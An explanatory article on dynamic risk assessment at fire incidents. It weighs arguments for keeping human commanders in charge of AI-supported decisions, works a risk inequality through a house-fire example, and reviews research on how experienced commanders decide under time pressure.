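# Human judgment and dynamic risk assessment as limits on AI decision support

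## The claim that some risk decisions need a person

An incident commander is the officer in charge of an emergency scene. When a crew arrives at a burning house and a neighbor thinks someone is still inside, the commander decides whether firefighters go in. Going in may save a life, but it may also kill a firefighter if a floor gives way or the hot gases under a ceiling ignite. The commander can see only part of the building, hears reports that may be wrong, and has perhaps a minute or two to decide. Then the fire grows, or a hose line starts to hold it, and the commander has to decide again.

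Fire services use the term "dynamic risk assessment" for continuously identifying, weighing and controlling risk while an incident is changing. Nurses with a patient who is getting worse and pilots flying toward a storm do much the same thing under other names. Many safety researchers and practitioners hold that artificial intelligence can support this work but cannot take it over.

In safety practice, a hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as the smoke or the weakened floor. Risk combines the chance that a hazard will cause harm with how bad the harm would be. The weakened floor poses a grave risk to a crew standing on it but almost none to a crew on the lawn. A control measure is a step that lowers the risk, such as having a second crew wait at the door or fighting the fire from outside.

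The decision at the house has two parts. The first is to estimate *p*, the probability that someone inside is alive and the crew can reach them, and *q*, the probability that the entry kills a firefighter. Both are matters of fact, so a statistical model could in principle estimate them, and over enough fires its owners could check the estimates. The second part is to decide how large *p* must be to justify a given *q*, and no record of past fires contains the answer. A service that accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a firefighter when the chance of a rescue is one in two, but not when it is one in a hundred, has made a judgment about when to risk a firefighter's life for someone else's.

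### Three arguments for keeping a person

The case for a human decision-maker rests on three arguments, and any of them could fail while the others stand.

One argument is that the system lacks context. A model works from the data that people and sensors supply, while a commander in the street also notices the car in the driveway and the state of the crew. FireRescue1's *AI is an assistant, not an automator* reports a version of this argument from Dan Chuparkoff, a technology executive who spoke to fire leaders in August 2026. Chuparkoff said people have a "context advantage" because they know what the chief said yesterday and what failed at the last incident, while AI has none of this unless someone provides it. A department can therefore narrow the gap by adding inputs such as cameras, radio transcripts and building records. The argument is strongest for facts that nobody could put into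 a machine in time, or that the commander uses without being able to name. Evidence for it would be incidents, common enough to matter, where a person acted rightly on something the system could not have received. Evidence against it would include comparisons in which a system with ordinary inputs does as well as people at the scene, and accident reports in which the commander had the decisive fact and did nothing with it.

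Another argument is that the system cannot keep up with change. A forecast of a fire's spread may be sound when it arrives but useless once a window breaks. If conditions have moved outside the range of the system's training data, its output may look as confident as before. The argument can't rest on speed alone, since a sensor can report every second, which is faster than any officer can take in reports. People also cling to their first reading of a scene. A fair test would give a person and the system the same incident, in which later signs contradict the early ones, and time how long each takes to revise. The result would support the argument if the system kept its old answer or didn't warn that its answer may be unreliable, and would weaken it, at least for that kind of incident, if the system revised sooner than the person and got it right.

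The remaining argument is about accountability. Nobody can discipline a model, or make it explain itself to a bereaved family in a way the family would accept. Alex Fisher directs the Center for Innovation at the Center for Public Safety Excellence, a US body that accredits fire departments. In FireRescue1's *Strategic Scan insights*, Fisher expects that someone will eventually make a decision based on inaccurate AI-generated information, and asks who will be accountable. Records and experiments could test part of the argument by showing whether people decide more carefully when they must answer for the result. Another part concerns institutions, because a department or a manufacturer might answer for a machine's decision, and legal duties already settle some of that. Cases in which nobody answered for a harm would support the argument, but it would be weaker if people were blamed for decisions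 they had no real power over, because they would then be little more than scapegoats. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, call this danger the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact.

### What the arguments could establish

People who use these arguments tend to slide between three conclusions:

- AI performs the task worse than a person does.
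- A person with AI performs it better than AI alone.
- A person ought to decide, whatever the performance.

The claim that AI performs worse than commanders and the claim that a person improves on the system need different evidence. A researcher can test the first by giving the same incidents to commanders and to a system and scoring both. Testing the second also requires a group of commanders who work with the system, because how well a pair performs can't be inferred from how well each member performs alone.

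A commander's review can improve or worsen a model's decisions, depending on which calls the commander reverses. Suppose, for illustration, that a model makes the right call in 90 incidents out of 100 and a commander working alone makes it in 80. The commander then reviews the model's calls and reverses 12 of them. If 8 reversals correct an error and 4 spoil a sound call, the pair scores 94, which is better than the model alone. If 4 correct an error and 8 spoil a sound call, the pair scores 86, which is better than the commander alone but worse than the model alone. A department that compared only its results before and after adopting the system would count this second case a success, without learning that the model alone would have made four more correct calls in every hundred. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence against it, can also increase the number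 of model errors that the commander leaves uncorrected.

The view that a person should decide, however well a machine performs, is a claim about what ought to happen, so no performance score can refute it. Someone may hold it while granting that the machine would save more lives, but they should then be willing to say how many lives the principle is worth. Poor performance by today's systems doesn't support the view either, because a reason based on performance would lapse once the systems improved. The arguments from context and from change are about performance. Only the argument from accountability can support a human decision even where the machine does well, and the choice of how much *q* to accept for how much *p* falls under that argument.

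### Where the person stands and what the machine does

"Keeping a person" can mean several arrangements. A decision support system informs or advises a person, who makes the decision. With a human in the loop, the system doesn't act until a person decides. At the house, for example, software might recommend pulling the crew out and wait for the commander to decide. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person monitors it and can step in. The software might sound the evacuation signal by itself when a sensor reading passes a limit, and the commander could cancel it.

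Kandikatla and Radeljić match these arrangements to the level of risk, with a human in the loop for medium and high risk and a human on the loop for low risk. Above both they set a "human in command", who has final authority over the system. They also concede that review takes time and may hinder urgent decisions. The burning house is both high-risk and urgent, so their rule requires a human in the loop in a case where they concede that review may hinder the decision. The evacuation signal suggests that the level of risk is the wrong criterion for choosing an arrangement, or at least not a sufficient one. The choice there depends on how the harm from waiting compares with the harm from a false alarm. Waiting a few seconds for approval may be dangerous if the roof is about to fall, but justified if a false alarm would pull a crew away from a trapped child.

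In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split a task into four stages that designers can automate separately.

- **Gathering information.** The system senses and records. Emergency call centers use software that transcribes calls, one of the applications that CISA (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describes.
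- **Analyzing it.** The system combines data into an estimate or a prediction. Some fire departments use predictive analytics to assess fire risk before any incident.
- **Choosing.** The system ranks the options or selects one. Triage software can decide which emergency calls go to the front, where otherwise every call waits in the same queue.
- **Acting.** The system carries the choice out. Software that sounds the evacuation signal at the house by itself, without waiting for the commander's word, has reached this stage.

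Each stage can be more or less automatic. Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-point scale for the choice itself. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person. The two kinds of loop are next to each other in the middle of the scale. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. The researchers advised automating gathering and analysis heavily where the equipment is reliable, and being much more cautious about automating the choice where a mistake would have serious consequences.

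That advice is close to what fire services say now, but a commander who makes the final choice still relies on information from the earlier stages. If software mistranscribes a call and drops a sentence, or rates a building as low-risk from old records, the error still affects the decision, even though a person formally makes it. In Seattle, a 2019 memo warned that AI could introduce bias based on accents, disabilities and race. According to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026), the warning went unaddressed before the fire department began using AI on live medical calls in 2023, and experts have since called for suspending its use until the public can see an evaluation. Problems with accents would arise while the software was processing the caller's speech, before anyone made a decision.

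### Models and emergency services in late 2026

The strongest general-purpose models now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and during 2026 AI systems settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Chuparkoff told the August audience that AI tends to produce the consensus answer and gets worse as the problem gets weirder, a premise still common in the fire service. That no longer holds as a general claim, because those open problems had no consensus answer for a model to repeat, but it may still hold for decisions on the fireground. A machine or an expert can check a proof or a program, and a model that fails can try again. The commander gets one attempt on partial information, and often never finds out whether the other choice would have gone better. Success at mathematics is good evidence that models can reason about unfamiliar problems,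 but much weaker evidence about how they would handle a single decision made in smoke, which nobody can rerun.

Emergency services use far less than this. In *Survey*, Carey (2026) reports that 42% of 911 centers are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The 740 emergency communications professionals surveyed wanted it to start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) appears to cover the same research, by the professional association APCO International and the vendor RapidSOS. Its higher figure presumably depends on what counts as exploring. The same pattern is sharper in fire departments. Of 156 respondents from accredited departments, 24 used AI for after-action reports and similar work, 20 for predictive analytics and fire risk assessment, 5 for incident command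 and strategy, and 3 for keeping account of crews on the fireground. Only 14% of departments had a formal AI policy. About 47% planned to adopt AI in operations, but mostly for work away from the fire, such as preplanning and deciding station locations. The Center for Public Safety Excellence (CPSE) gathered these data in July 2025, so current use may well be higher.

### The services' own view

People in these services mostly agree that some decisions should stay with a person. In the National Fire Protection Association podcast *Artificial Intelligence and the Fire Service* (2024), CPSE's chief executive, Preet Bassi, doubted that AI would ever replace human decision-makers on the fireground. Two fire chiefs on CPSE's podcast said it would never replace an incident commander's "gut feeling". The 911 staff in Carey's report broadly agreed that it will never replace human public safety workers.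 Dislike of the technology alone doesn't explain this view, since 59% of the fire officials in the CPSE survey were comfortable with AI and 18% were uncomfortable.

Such people know the work, so their view carries some weight. But they also have a stake in the answer, and only 5 of 156 respondents used AI for incident command, so few of them can have seen a system attempt what they say it will never do. "Never" also leaves it unclear whether they mean that a machine would decide worse or that it should not decide at all. And sometimes no person is available to decide. TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* explains that New Orleans uses AI to screen some duplicate calls about vehicle crashes when no human call-taker is free. Without it, those callers would wait longer.

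A commander's gut feeling can be tested for performance just as a model can. Chuparkoff objected that a system may pick an answer because it has a 40% probability of being correct, which would be unacceptable for an incident commander. That is a good objection if the commander's own hunches are right more than 40% of the time, but their success rate, unlike the system's probability, isn't displayed on a screen.

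## How a dynamic risk assessment is carried out

In 1996 a fire crew reached a small terraced house in Blaina, south Wales, that was well alight and full of smoke. Two firefighters ran in, carried out a child they found upstairs, and went back to look for another. Then a backdraught, the explosion that can follow when fresh air reaches the hot gases of an oxygen-starved fire, slammed the front door and jammed it, trapping them inside. Both firefighters and the child died. Tissington and Flin write in *Assessing risk in dynamic situations* that the explosion came about three minutes after the crew arrived, that nobody had foreseen a backdraught in such an ordinary fire, and that the deaths helped change how British fire services thought about risk.

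British law already required employers to assess risks, record the assessments and put controls in place. Employers normally do this by making the workplace safe, but a burning house may be impossible to make safe. The Home Office's *Dynamic management of risk at operational incidents* (1998), a guide for fire brigades, focuses instead on making the firefighter safe. The brigade provides selection, training, information, equipment and supervision. Firefighters must be competent, watchful, disciplined and aware of their own limits. Ministers wrote in the foreword that many of the procedures were already good practice. The guide was partly meant to put them in writing, since the law required brigades to formalize what they did.

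The Home Office divided the work into three levels. At the strategic level, chief officers and the fire authority set policy, priorities and resources. At the systematic level, brigade departments study the kinds of incident crews are likely to meet and prepare equipment, procedures and training for them. The dynamic level is the incident itself, where the Home Office defines the aim of dynamic risk assessment as putting in place the controls needed for an acceptable level of safety. By then, people who had weeks to think have already settled much of what the commander will choose from in seconds.

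### The loop, and what goes into each step

The dynamic level runs as a loop. Its inputs are measurements of the current situation, forecasts of what will happen, and value judgments about how much one outcome matters compared with another. Software can supply the measurements and forecasts, at least in principle. To return to the burning house, with some invented detail, the fire is in the kitchen at the back, a neighbor says the tenant sleeps upstairs, and the first engine has brought a commander and four firefighters.

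The commander begins by evaluating the situation, the tasks and the people at risk. The information comes from the control room during the drive, any building plans or risk cards on the engine, what the crew can see, and a count of the people and equipment available. Nearly all of this is measurement, though some of it may be wrong, and the Home Office warned officers not to rely too much on stored information until someone had confirmed it at the scene. Software could help a good deal by supplying building records, thermal images or each firefighter's position. But even listing the hazards takes some forecasting, as at Blaina, where the crew could see the smoke but it didn't occur to them that it might explode.

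Next the commander selects a system of work, which is an agreed way of doing a task with a set crew, equipment and order of actions. The commander starts with the procedures that crews have trained on and checks that the people assigned to the job are competent at it. Two firefighters in breathing apparatus could take a hose through the front door and up the stairs, or they could put a ladder to the bedroom window. A program could look up the procedures and training records, but choosing between the stairs and the ladder requires predicting which route will get the crew to the tenant sooner and which will leave them a way out.

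The commander then asks whether the risks are proportional to the benefits. British safety law allows this weighing because, as *Health and safety management* from the National Fire Chiefs Council (NFCC), which publishes the UK's national guidance, explains, employers must do what is reasonably practicable and need not eliminate every risk. Under the 1998 guide, firefighters may risk their lives "a lot, in a highly calculated manner" for saveable lives and "a little" for saveable property, but not at all for lives or property already lost. The commander has to predict whether a life is saveable, but how much danger counts as "a lot", and whether a stranger's life justifies it, are value judgments. Tissington and Flin quote a fire service manual from 1999 in which firefighters will take only "some risk" for saveable lives. Fires had not become more dangerous in that year, so if the change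 was more than a matter of wording, the service had revised its judgment of how much danger to accept.

If the risks are too high, the commander looks for additional controls, such as a safety officer who only watches for danger, or a second hose crew to protect the stairs. Adding controls can delay the entry. If the second crew is two minutes away, waiting for it makes the entry safer but leaves the tenant breathing smoke for two more minutes. A model of fire growth might forecast both effects better than an officer can, but whether the remaining risk is acceptable is again a value judgment.

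The last step in the cycle is to reassess the plan with its new controls. If the benefits now outweigh the risks, the commander makes sure that everyone understands the goal, their own part in it and the safety measures, and then the crew proceeds. If the benefits don't outweigh the risks, the crew holds back and the commander considers another way of doing the job.

### One house, ten minutes apart

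In NFCC's *Positive safety culture*, the fire chiefs ask decision-makers to weigh the value and likelihood of the benefits against the seriousness and likelihood of the harm. Written as an inequality, a commander should send the crew in, or leave it in, when

*p* × *V* > *q* × *C*

As before, *p* is the chance of a rescue and *q* the chance that the entry kills a firefighter. *V* is the value of the rescue and *C* the cost of the firefighter's death. Dividing both sides puts the forecasts on one side and the values on the other:

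*p*/*q* > *C*/*V*

The service in the earlier example accepted a *p*/*q* of 500 and refused one of 10, so it had set *C* somewhere between 10 and 500 times *V*, though it never wrote a number down. That looks harsh on the tenant, but it may be partly because a firefighter in trouble draws other crews away from the search and into danger.

On arrival, the front bedroom window is still clear of smoke and the stairs are sound. Say *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.001. The commander sends two firefighters up the stairs with a hose.

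Ten minutes later they have searched the front bedroom and found nobody. Only the back bedroom, over the kitchen, is left. Flames now show at its window, so *p* has dropped to perhaps 0.01. The floor is also more dangerous. Morris, a retired US fire chief, cites laboratory tests in which some lightweight, unprotected floor trusses collapsed without warning 6.5 minutes after flames reached them. An officer in the street may not know how this floor was built, but a database could supply that information. Suppose *q* is now 0.02. The table adds a moment halfway between, and gives the answer for a service that values the two lives equally and for one that sets *C* at 20 times *V*.

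| Moment | *p* | *q* | *p*/*q* | If *C* = *V* | If *C* = 20*V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 0.5 | 0.001 | 500 | Go in | Go in |
| 5 minutes | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | Stay in | Come out |
| 10 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 | Come out | Come out |

Both services give the same order on arrival and both have reversed it by ten minutes, so at those two moments the only help a commander could want from a machine is better forecasts. At five minutes, the services agree on every fact but give opposite orders, so even a perfect model of the fire would not resolve their disagreement.

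A fire authority could choose a figure for *C*/*V* months ahead and load it into a program. Software could then apply the value judgment, and the officer would not have to make it at the fire. People would still choose the number and have to defend it in public. The maxim is also a value judgment that the service makes in advance, but it is worded vaguely enough to fit many fires. Tissington and Flin concede that "some" and "a little" may not satisfy an empiricist, but they think a commander can use them.

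The inequality compares one way of going in with doing nothing, while the loop requires the commander to consider other systems of work. At five minutes the stricter service would pull its crew off the stairs, but a ladder to the back window, with a *p* of 0.08 and a *q* of 0.001, has a ratio of 80 and passes easily. Once the crew is inside, *q* should count only the extra danger of staying, because leaving is dangerous too. The inequality also omits injuries and the difference between a firefighter who accepted some danger with the job and a tenant who accepted none.

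It also makes no distinction between a guess and a well-tested estimate of the same value. On arrival, *q* could be almost 25 times higher before the stricter service changed its answer, but that margin covers only the hazards included in the estimate. At Blaina, no one's estimate had included the hazard that killed the crew.

### From the first minutes to the last engine

The commander repeats the loop for as long as the incident lasts, but the Home Office distinguished three stages with different concerns. In the initial stage the danger is acting before thinking, since a wrong decision may be irreversible. In the development stage new hazards appear, crews tire and messages get lost between parts of the site. Stress also damages decisions, for example when an officer works only on the task they feel competent at and neglects the rest. In the closing stage there is little left to save,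 so *V* in the inequality is close to zero and even a small *q* is hard to justify. Officers should then halt work without hesitation. They should also debrief crews before they leave and record near misses.

Firefighters don't have to wait for the incident commander before stopping work. Under the 1998 guide, every rank has the authority and duty to take immediate action for safety, because small teams often work where no officer can see them. The current NFCC guidance, *Select the tactical mode*, keeps a version of this rule. When the decision is to stay out of the hazard area, an officer in charge of one sector of an incident must get permission before sending people in. If conditions change fast, the same officer may act first in the interests of safety and tell the incident commander afterwards. Sending people in therefore requires more authority than withdrawing them. A service that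 wanted to give software some power to act could apply the same rule, though a needless withdrawal can lead to a death if someone is still inside.

How far a firefighter may depart from orders for other reasons is less settled. The public inquiry into the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London recommended that the National Fire Chiefs Council (NFCC) consider whether to discourage firefighters from departing from their instructions on their own initiative. NFCC's *Ineffective decision-making by non-command personnel* (2026) announces new guidance in response and acknowledges that firefighters without a command role also make complex decisions under pressure, often with incomplete information.

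### Tactical mode and the written assessment

Under today's guidance, the commander also declares the result as a tactical mode, which is offensive if crews are in the hazard area and defensive if they are all outside it. The declaration goes to everyone at the scene and to the control room, which records it. An archived command manual released by London Fire Brigade includes sample messages. On arrival at the burning house, the commander might report "offensive mode" with "persons reported". At ten minutes, the commander would report that an emergency evacuation is in progress, still in offensive mode because the mode doesn't change until the last firefighter is out. The time stamp on that message shows when the commander decided to withdraw.

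A tracking system could measure whether anyone is in the hazard area, but deciding what to do when the commander can't yet tell how dangerous the building is involves a value judgment, and services differ on it. The NFCC insists that there is no default mode, partly to avoid excessive caution and indecision. The ACT Fire Brigade, which serves the Australian capital, does set a default. Under its *Dynamic Risk assessment overview*, a commander who isn't comfortable declaring offensive mode must declare defensive mode until more information or better controls arrive, an approach the brigade calls "Default to Defensive". Under the British rule, crews might enter a building that a few more facts would have kept them out of. The Australian rule could delay entry long enough that someone inside dies. Software with a fallback setting for missing data would have one of these preferences built in,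 even if its designers hadn't thought about it.

As the incident goes on or grows more complex, a slower process takes over the detail. NFCC's *Risk assessment at an incident* calls for an analytical risk assessment, formally recorded, as soon as time or resources permit and at suitable intervals after that. In the London Fire Brigade manual, a competent person lists the hazards, the risks and the controls and takes the findings to the commander, who still has to approve the tactical mode. The review may confirm the plan or change it. This is the part of the process where software has the best opening, because there is time to check its draft against the building. A draft made from radio traffic and sensor data would, however, contain only what reached the system, and an officer who signed it without looking round would add nothing. (How quickly people and models notice that an old assessment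 no longer fits is a later subject.)

### The same words outside the fire service

Other employers also use the term, usually without the element of rescue. NHS Employers' *Improving the personal safety of lone workers* applies it to health staff who work alone. These staff assess "immediate and unfolding risks" to themselves and withdraw as soon as possible if they feel in serious danger. The Ministry of Defence's *Chapter 8 Safety Risk Assessment and Safe Systems of Work* defines it as an assessment made immediately before or during an activity that builds on existing assessments. Kelsi's *Dynamic risk assessment procedure*, from Kent in south-east England, warns that it does not replace a formal assessment.

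Police and ambulance services use dynamic risk assessment in a way that is closer to its use on the fireground. The College of Policing's *Risk assessment* describes a range from generic assessments for planned operations to dynamic ones in emergencies. It adds that no single agency can at first grasp every relevant aspect of an emergency, a point the fire service loop leaves out. For example, the police may know that a man in the house has a knife when the fire commander does not. *How dynamic risk assessments are utilised by first responders*, a presentation by Wilson, a serving British police officer, reproduces the ambulance service's list of controls, which starts with eliminating the hazard, moves on to reducing and isolating it, and ends with protective equipment and discipline.

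Regulators also use the term in a quite different sense. *The development of dynamic risk assessment and its implications for occupational safety*, a 2021 discussion paper for the European Union's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), uses it to mean continuously updating a risk model with digital data. The idea comes from chemical plants. After the 2005 explosion at the Texas City oil refinery, researchers fed 11 years of incident records into a mathematical model and found that the risk of an accident had risen to 37 times its original level. Other researchers have proposed systems that refuse requests to carry out work that would push the risk above a target.

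Whether a machine can do dynamic risk assessment therefore depends on the kind of assessment. Software already does the kind used in chemical plants, on a scale no person could match. But a plant has fixed equipment, years of records and a risk target set in advance. The commander at a house fire has no such records for the building, and has to decide how much risk to accept as well as estimate it.

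### What an assessment in the head leaves behind

Officers write down almost none of the fireground process during an incident. ACT Fire Brigade says experience has shown that it is impractical to expect the officer in charge to fill in a checklist while also deploying and supervising crews. Tissington and Flin agree that there is no time to write answers down. They also found no replicable method behind the original model, which came from the expert views of a small number of fire officers and had not been tested when they wrote. They add that officers' real decisions tend not to follow a neat sequence of steps. They still value the model for training and debriefs, where it gives people a common language.

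This makes it hard to say how good the assessments are. When Tissington and Flin wrote, British fire services lost about one firefighter a year at incidents, out of some 50,000. Tissington and Flin took this as a sign that the services generally managed risk well. But the figure covers only one side of the inequality because it leaves out the people a service fails to rescue, so a service that never entered a burning building would have an even better record.

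The fire chiefs want services to judge a decision by its quality rather than its outcome, which is fair, since a sound decision can end in a death. But judging quality requires some record of the reasoning. "Offensive mode, persons reported" gives the decision and part of the reason, but not the commander's *p* or *q* or the hazards they considered. NFCC's *Decision-making* warns that people may learn less from debriefs when nobody recorded the rationale. It recommends decision logs, though at smaller incidents radio messages and a notebook may be enough.

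The same guidance contains a partial remedy, a rapid mental check that commanders should run before acting or as soon as possible afterwards. They ask themselves why they want to take the action, what they expect to happen, and whether the benefits justify the risks. The second answer is a forecast, and saying it aloud takes a few seconds. If a commander radioed "expect to reach the back bedroom in two minutes", people at a debrief could compare that with what happened, and researchers could compare it with a model's prediction for the same fire. The drawback is more talk on a channel that the crew inside may need.

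## How experienced commanders decide under time pressure

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) found that experienced fire officers usually considered only one option, and didn't feel that they were making decisions at all. The researchers asked 26 American officers, who averaged 23 years of firefighting, about incidents that had been hard to command. They had expected officers short of time to compare two options instead of many, and had thought even that a radical hypothesis. The officers' accounts also differ from the formal procedure, in which a commander assesses the scene, considers ways of doing the job, weighs the risks and then acts.

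### The fireground interviews

Each interview lasted about two hours. The officer first described the whole incident. The interviewers then went back through it on a timeline and asked what the officer had known and what else the officer had considered at each moment when they could have acted differently. The 32 incidents contained 156 of these decision points, and the officers made about 78% of the decisions in less than a minute. At 127 points, just over 80%, they recognized the situation as a familiar type and took the action that went with it. They compared options at only 18. At the other 11, they faced something unfamiliar and had to invent a response.

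The 80% figure depends on what counts as a decision. Officers often couldn't name an alternative, so the interviewers suggested one, sometimes an option that only a foolish novice would consider, and counted the moment as a decision point. If they had counted only the moments when the officer felt there was a choice, the share of decisions made by comparing options would have been much higher. The officers were also recalling the fires from memory, in some cases more than five years later, and nobody formally checked whether two coders would classify the same moment alike. Klein and colleagues offered the results as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence.

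The interview method makes the finding more credible than that suggests. The interviewers asked about rules and comparisons first, and turned to other explanations only when an officer reported neither. They also chose difficult incidents, which should have produced more deliberation than routine fires.

### From cue to action

Klein and colleagues built these accounts into a model of the recognition-primed decision, in which a person recognizes a situation as a familiar type and takes the action that fits it. The commander notices cues, such as the color of the smoke or the age of the building, and matches them to a pattern learned from many similar fires. The commander then expects certain things to happen next and thinks of possible actions, starting with the most typical. They consider these actions one at a time, never comparing two, and if there is time, they imagine carrying out each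 one at this particular scene. If the action would work, the commander gives the order. If it would nearly work, they adjust it, and if it would fail, they drop it and try the next.

One of the officers went through every step in under a minute. A semi-conscious woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was dangling from the supports of a road sign, where two firefighters held her arms and legs. The officer first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastened from the front and the woman was face down. He pictured his crew trying to turn her over above the drop and rejected it. A rescue strap had the same problem. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which can be fastened from behind, and called for one.

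The belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, so it was too loose on the slender woman. She slipped through it and fell as the crew guided her down, and a second crew on a ladder below caught her. The officer realized only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. Crews no longer thought of rope as a main rescue tool, so it wasn't among the options he considered. Evaluating options one at a time let him give an order quickly, but he stopped at the first one that seemed good enough, and when he imagined carrying it out, he accounted for the woman's position but not her size.

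A failed expectation can also save a crew. Another officer led his men into a burning house and aimed water at what looked like the seat of the fire, at the back. The water had less effect than it should have, and the room was getting very hot and oddly quiet. He had no idea why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues thought he had noticed that the heat, noise and effect of the water didn't fit together as they usually do. The story is limited as evidence because an officer who pulls a crew out on a bad feeling, and whose floor then holds, has nothing memorable to tell an interviewer, so nobody knows how often such feelings are false alarms.

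### Seeing, understanding and anticipating

The officer in the house saw that something was wrong without understanding what. Endsley (1995), in *Toward a theory of situation awareness in dynamic systems*, treats seeing and understanding as separate levels of situation awareness. Level 1 is perceiving the elements of a situation, level 2 is understanding what they mean together, and level 3 is anticipating what will happen next. In the burning house with the missing tenant, a commander at level 1 sees flames at the back bedroom window. At level 2, the commander understands that the fire has spread up from the kitchen and is weakening the bedroom floor. At level 3, the commander expects the floor to give way before the crew can finish the search. Estimating the chance of a rescue or of losing a firefighter requires a forecast, so a commander who stops at level 2 has not yet estimated either.

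In *An investigation of operational decision making in situ*, Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) looked for these levels at real emergencies. They fitted head-mounted cameras to 23 incident commanders from six British fire services and filmed 33 incidents, including an animal rescue and a motorway coach crash with more than 60 casualties. Within a day, each commander watched the footage and explained what they had been thinking. The researchers coded the activity as situation assessment, plan formulation or plan execution, and counted how often each kind followed each of the others. For example, they coded "No sign of any fire or smoke in the back" as assessment and an order to turn on a fan and open the windows as execution.

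Commanders usually went straight from assessment to action, rather than to planning as the official model assumed. In each commander's first filmed incident, the probability of going directly from assessment to execution was 0.78, and in 27 of the 33 incidents the first move out of assessment was to execution. An average incident contained about 41 instances of assessment, 17 of execution and fewer than 6 of planning. Anticipation, Endsley's level 3, was rare.

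Lack of time alone doesn't explain this. The pattern was much the same at the 13 low-risk incidents and at 9 dangerous ones where the commander had time to wait. At one of those 9, a driver was trapped in a car but not badly hurt, and the paramedics were in no hurry.

Commanders with more years in their role did not go straight to action more often, as one might expect if the habit comes from experience of past fires. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues point out that nearly everyone did it, which left little variation to correlate with anything. After acting, commanders did follow the official loop and went back to assessing the scene with a probability of 0.90, so they were reassessing constantly even though they seldom planned aloud.

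Cohen-Hatton and colleagues did not measure whether the decisions were good. A commander who gives an order straight after a glance may be an expert who does not need to deliberate, or may be making a mistake quickly, and the coding does not distinguish between the two. The coding also depends on what people said and did on camera, so it may have missed plans that commanders made silently.

### Teaching commanders to stop and check

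*Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes in Virtual and Simulated Fire and Rescue*, by Cohen-Hatton and Honey, describes three experiments that tested whether training could change the habit in experienced commanders. In each experiment, half the commanders received an hour of conventional training, while the other half spent the hour practicing the rapid mental check of goals, expectations and risks that is now in the national guidance. The commanders then took command of simulated incidents, in virtual reality in the first experiment, on a training ground with real crews in the second, and at a house the researchers had set on fire in the third.

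In all three settings, the conventionally trained commanders mostly went straight from assessment to action, as commanders had at real incidents. Those who had learned the check formed explicit plans much more often. The table shows the average number of times a commander showed anticipation and the average time commanders took to respond to a surprise, such as news that a missing child was in a different room.

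| Setting | Commanders | Anticipation: conventional | Anticipation: with check | Response: conventional | Response: with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality | 46 | 4.95 | 11.79 | 5.73 s | 4.45 s |
| Training ground | 10 | 3.20 | 4.80 | 2.59 s | 1.76 s |
| Live house fire | 24 | 0.92 | 4.92 | 1.50 s | 2.67 s |

The gain in anticipation was statistically significant in virtual reality and at the live fire, but not among the ten commanders on the training ground. None of the differences in response time were significant, which is reassuring, although the live-fire sample of 24 commanders was too small to rule out a delay of about a second.

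The benefit to the commanders is less certain. People who have just practiced stating their goals will state more goals, and the coders would count some of that talk as planning. Cohen-Hatton and Honey concede that the training may have changed what commanders made explicit, and say they don't know whether it improved decisions or communication with crews. The question about benefits and risks, which is central to a dynamic risk assessment, was also the hardest to instill. Commanders with the new training raised it significantly more often only at the live fire, and even there they raised it only about twice per incident.

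The fire chiefs built national guidance on this work anyway. Their decision control process has four parts: situation, plan, decision controls and action. Under the NFCC guidance, a commander may go directly from situation to action when a cue prompts an intuitive decision, provided they still apply the decision controls. This model is more realistic than the one it replaced because it starts from what commanders do. According to Cardiff University's *Improving decision-making in the emergency services*, the controls entered the joint doctrine of the British emergency services in July 2016, less than a year after the experiments were published. The university credits the process with more effective decisions, which is a stronger claim than the experiments support.

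### Breaking the rules in the wrong place

Recognition works by matching a scene to a familiar type, so it ought to be least useful when a scene calls for an unusual response. British services have standard procedures for routine incidents but allow commanders to depart from them under stated conditions, such as the need to save a life. Butler, Bowers and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*, tested whether 43 commanders used this discretion where the guidance permits it. Each commander ran two simulated incidents. Departure was justified in one, where five children had fallen down a sinkhole in a remote place, but not in the other, where a fire was contained in one flat of a high-rise block and nobody was in danger.

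Ten of the commanders departed from procedure at the sinkhole and 23 did so at the flat. Only five used discretion at the sinkhole and kept to procedure at the flat, as the guidance intends, while 18 did the reverse. A blood test of immune function indicated that the sinkhole was more stressful, although the commanders' own stress ratings differed clearly at only one of four checks. Butler and colleagues suggest that stress makes people fall back on rules, which would make flexible thinking hardest in the emergencies that most need it.

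At least half of the result has a simpler explanation. At the sinkhole, the departures from procedure included lowering a firefighter with equipment that could not bring them back up and sending a crew down two ladders tied together. A commander might reasonably refuse both as too dangerous, since the guidance permits discretion but doesn't require it. At the flat, the departure was to fight a small fire with one crew before a second was ready to protect it. The 23 who did this are harder to excuse, because they had a suitable procedure and no life to save, and they exposed a crew to extra danger for little benefit.

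People may also differ in how they react to pressure. *Situation awareness and habitual or resting bias* (Catherwood, 2022) reports tests of fire personnel in simulated incidents and suggests that stress brings out a person's habitual bias. Some accept too little information and miss things, while others accept too much and raise false alarms. Telling all commanders to trust their instincts more, or less, would presumably help some and harm the rest.

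### When intuition deserves trust

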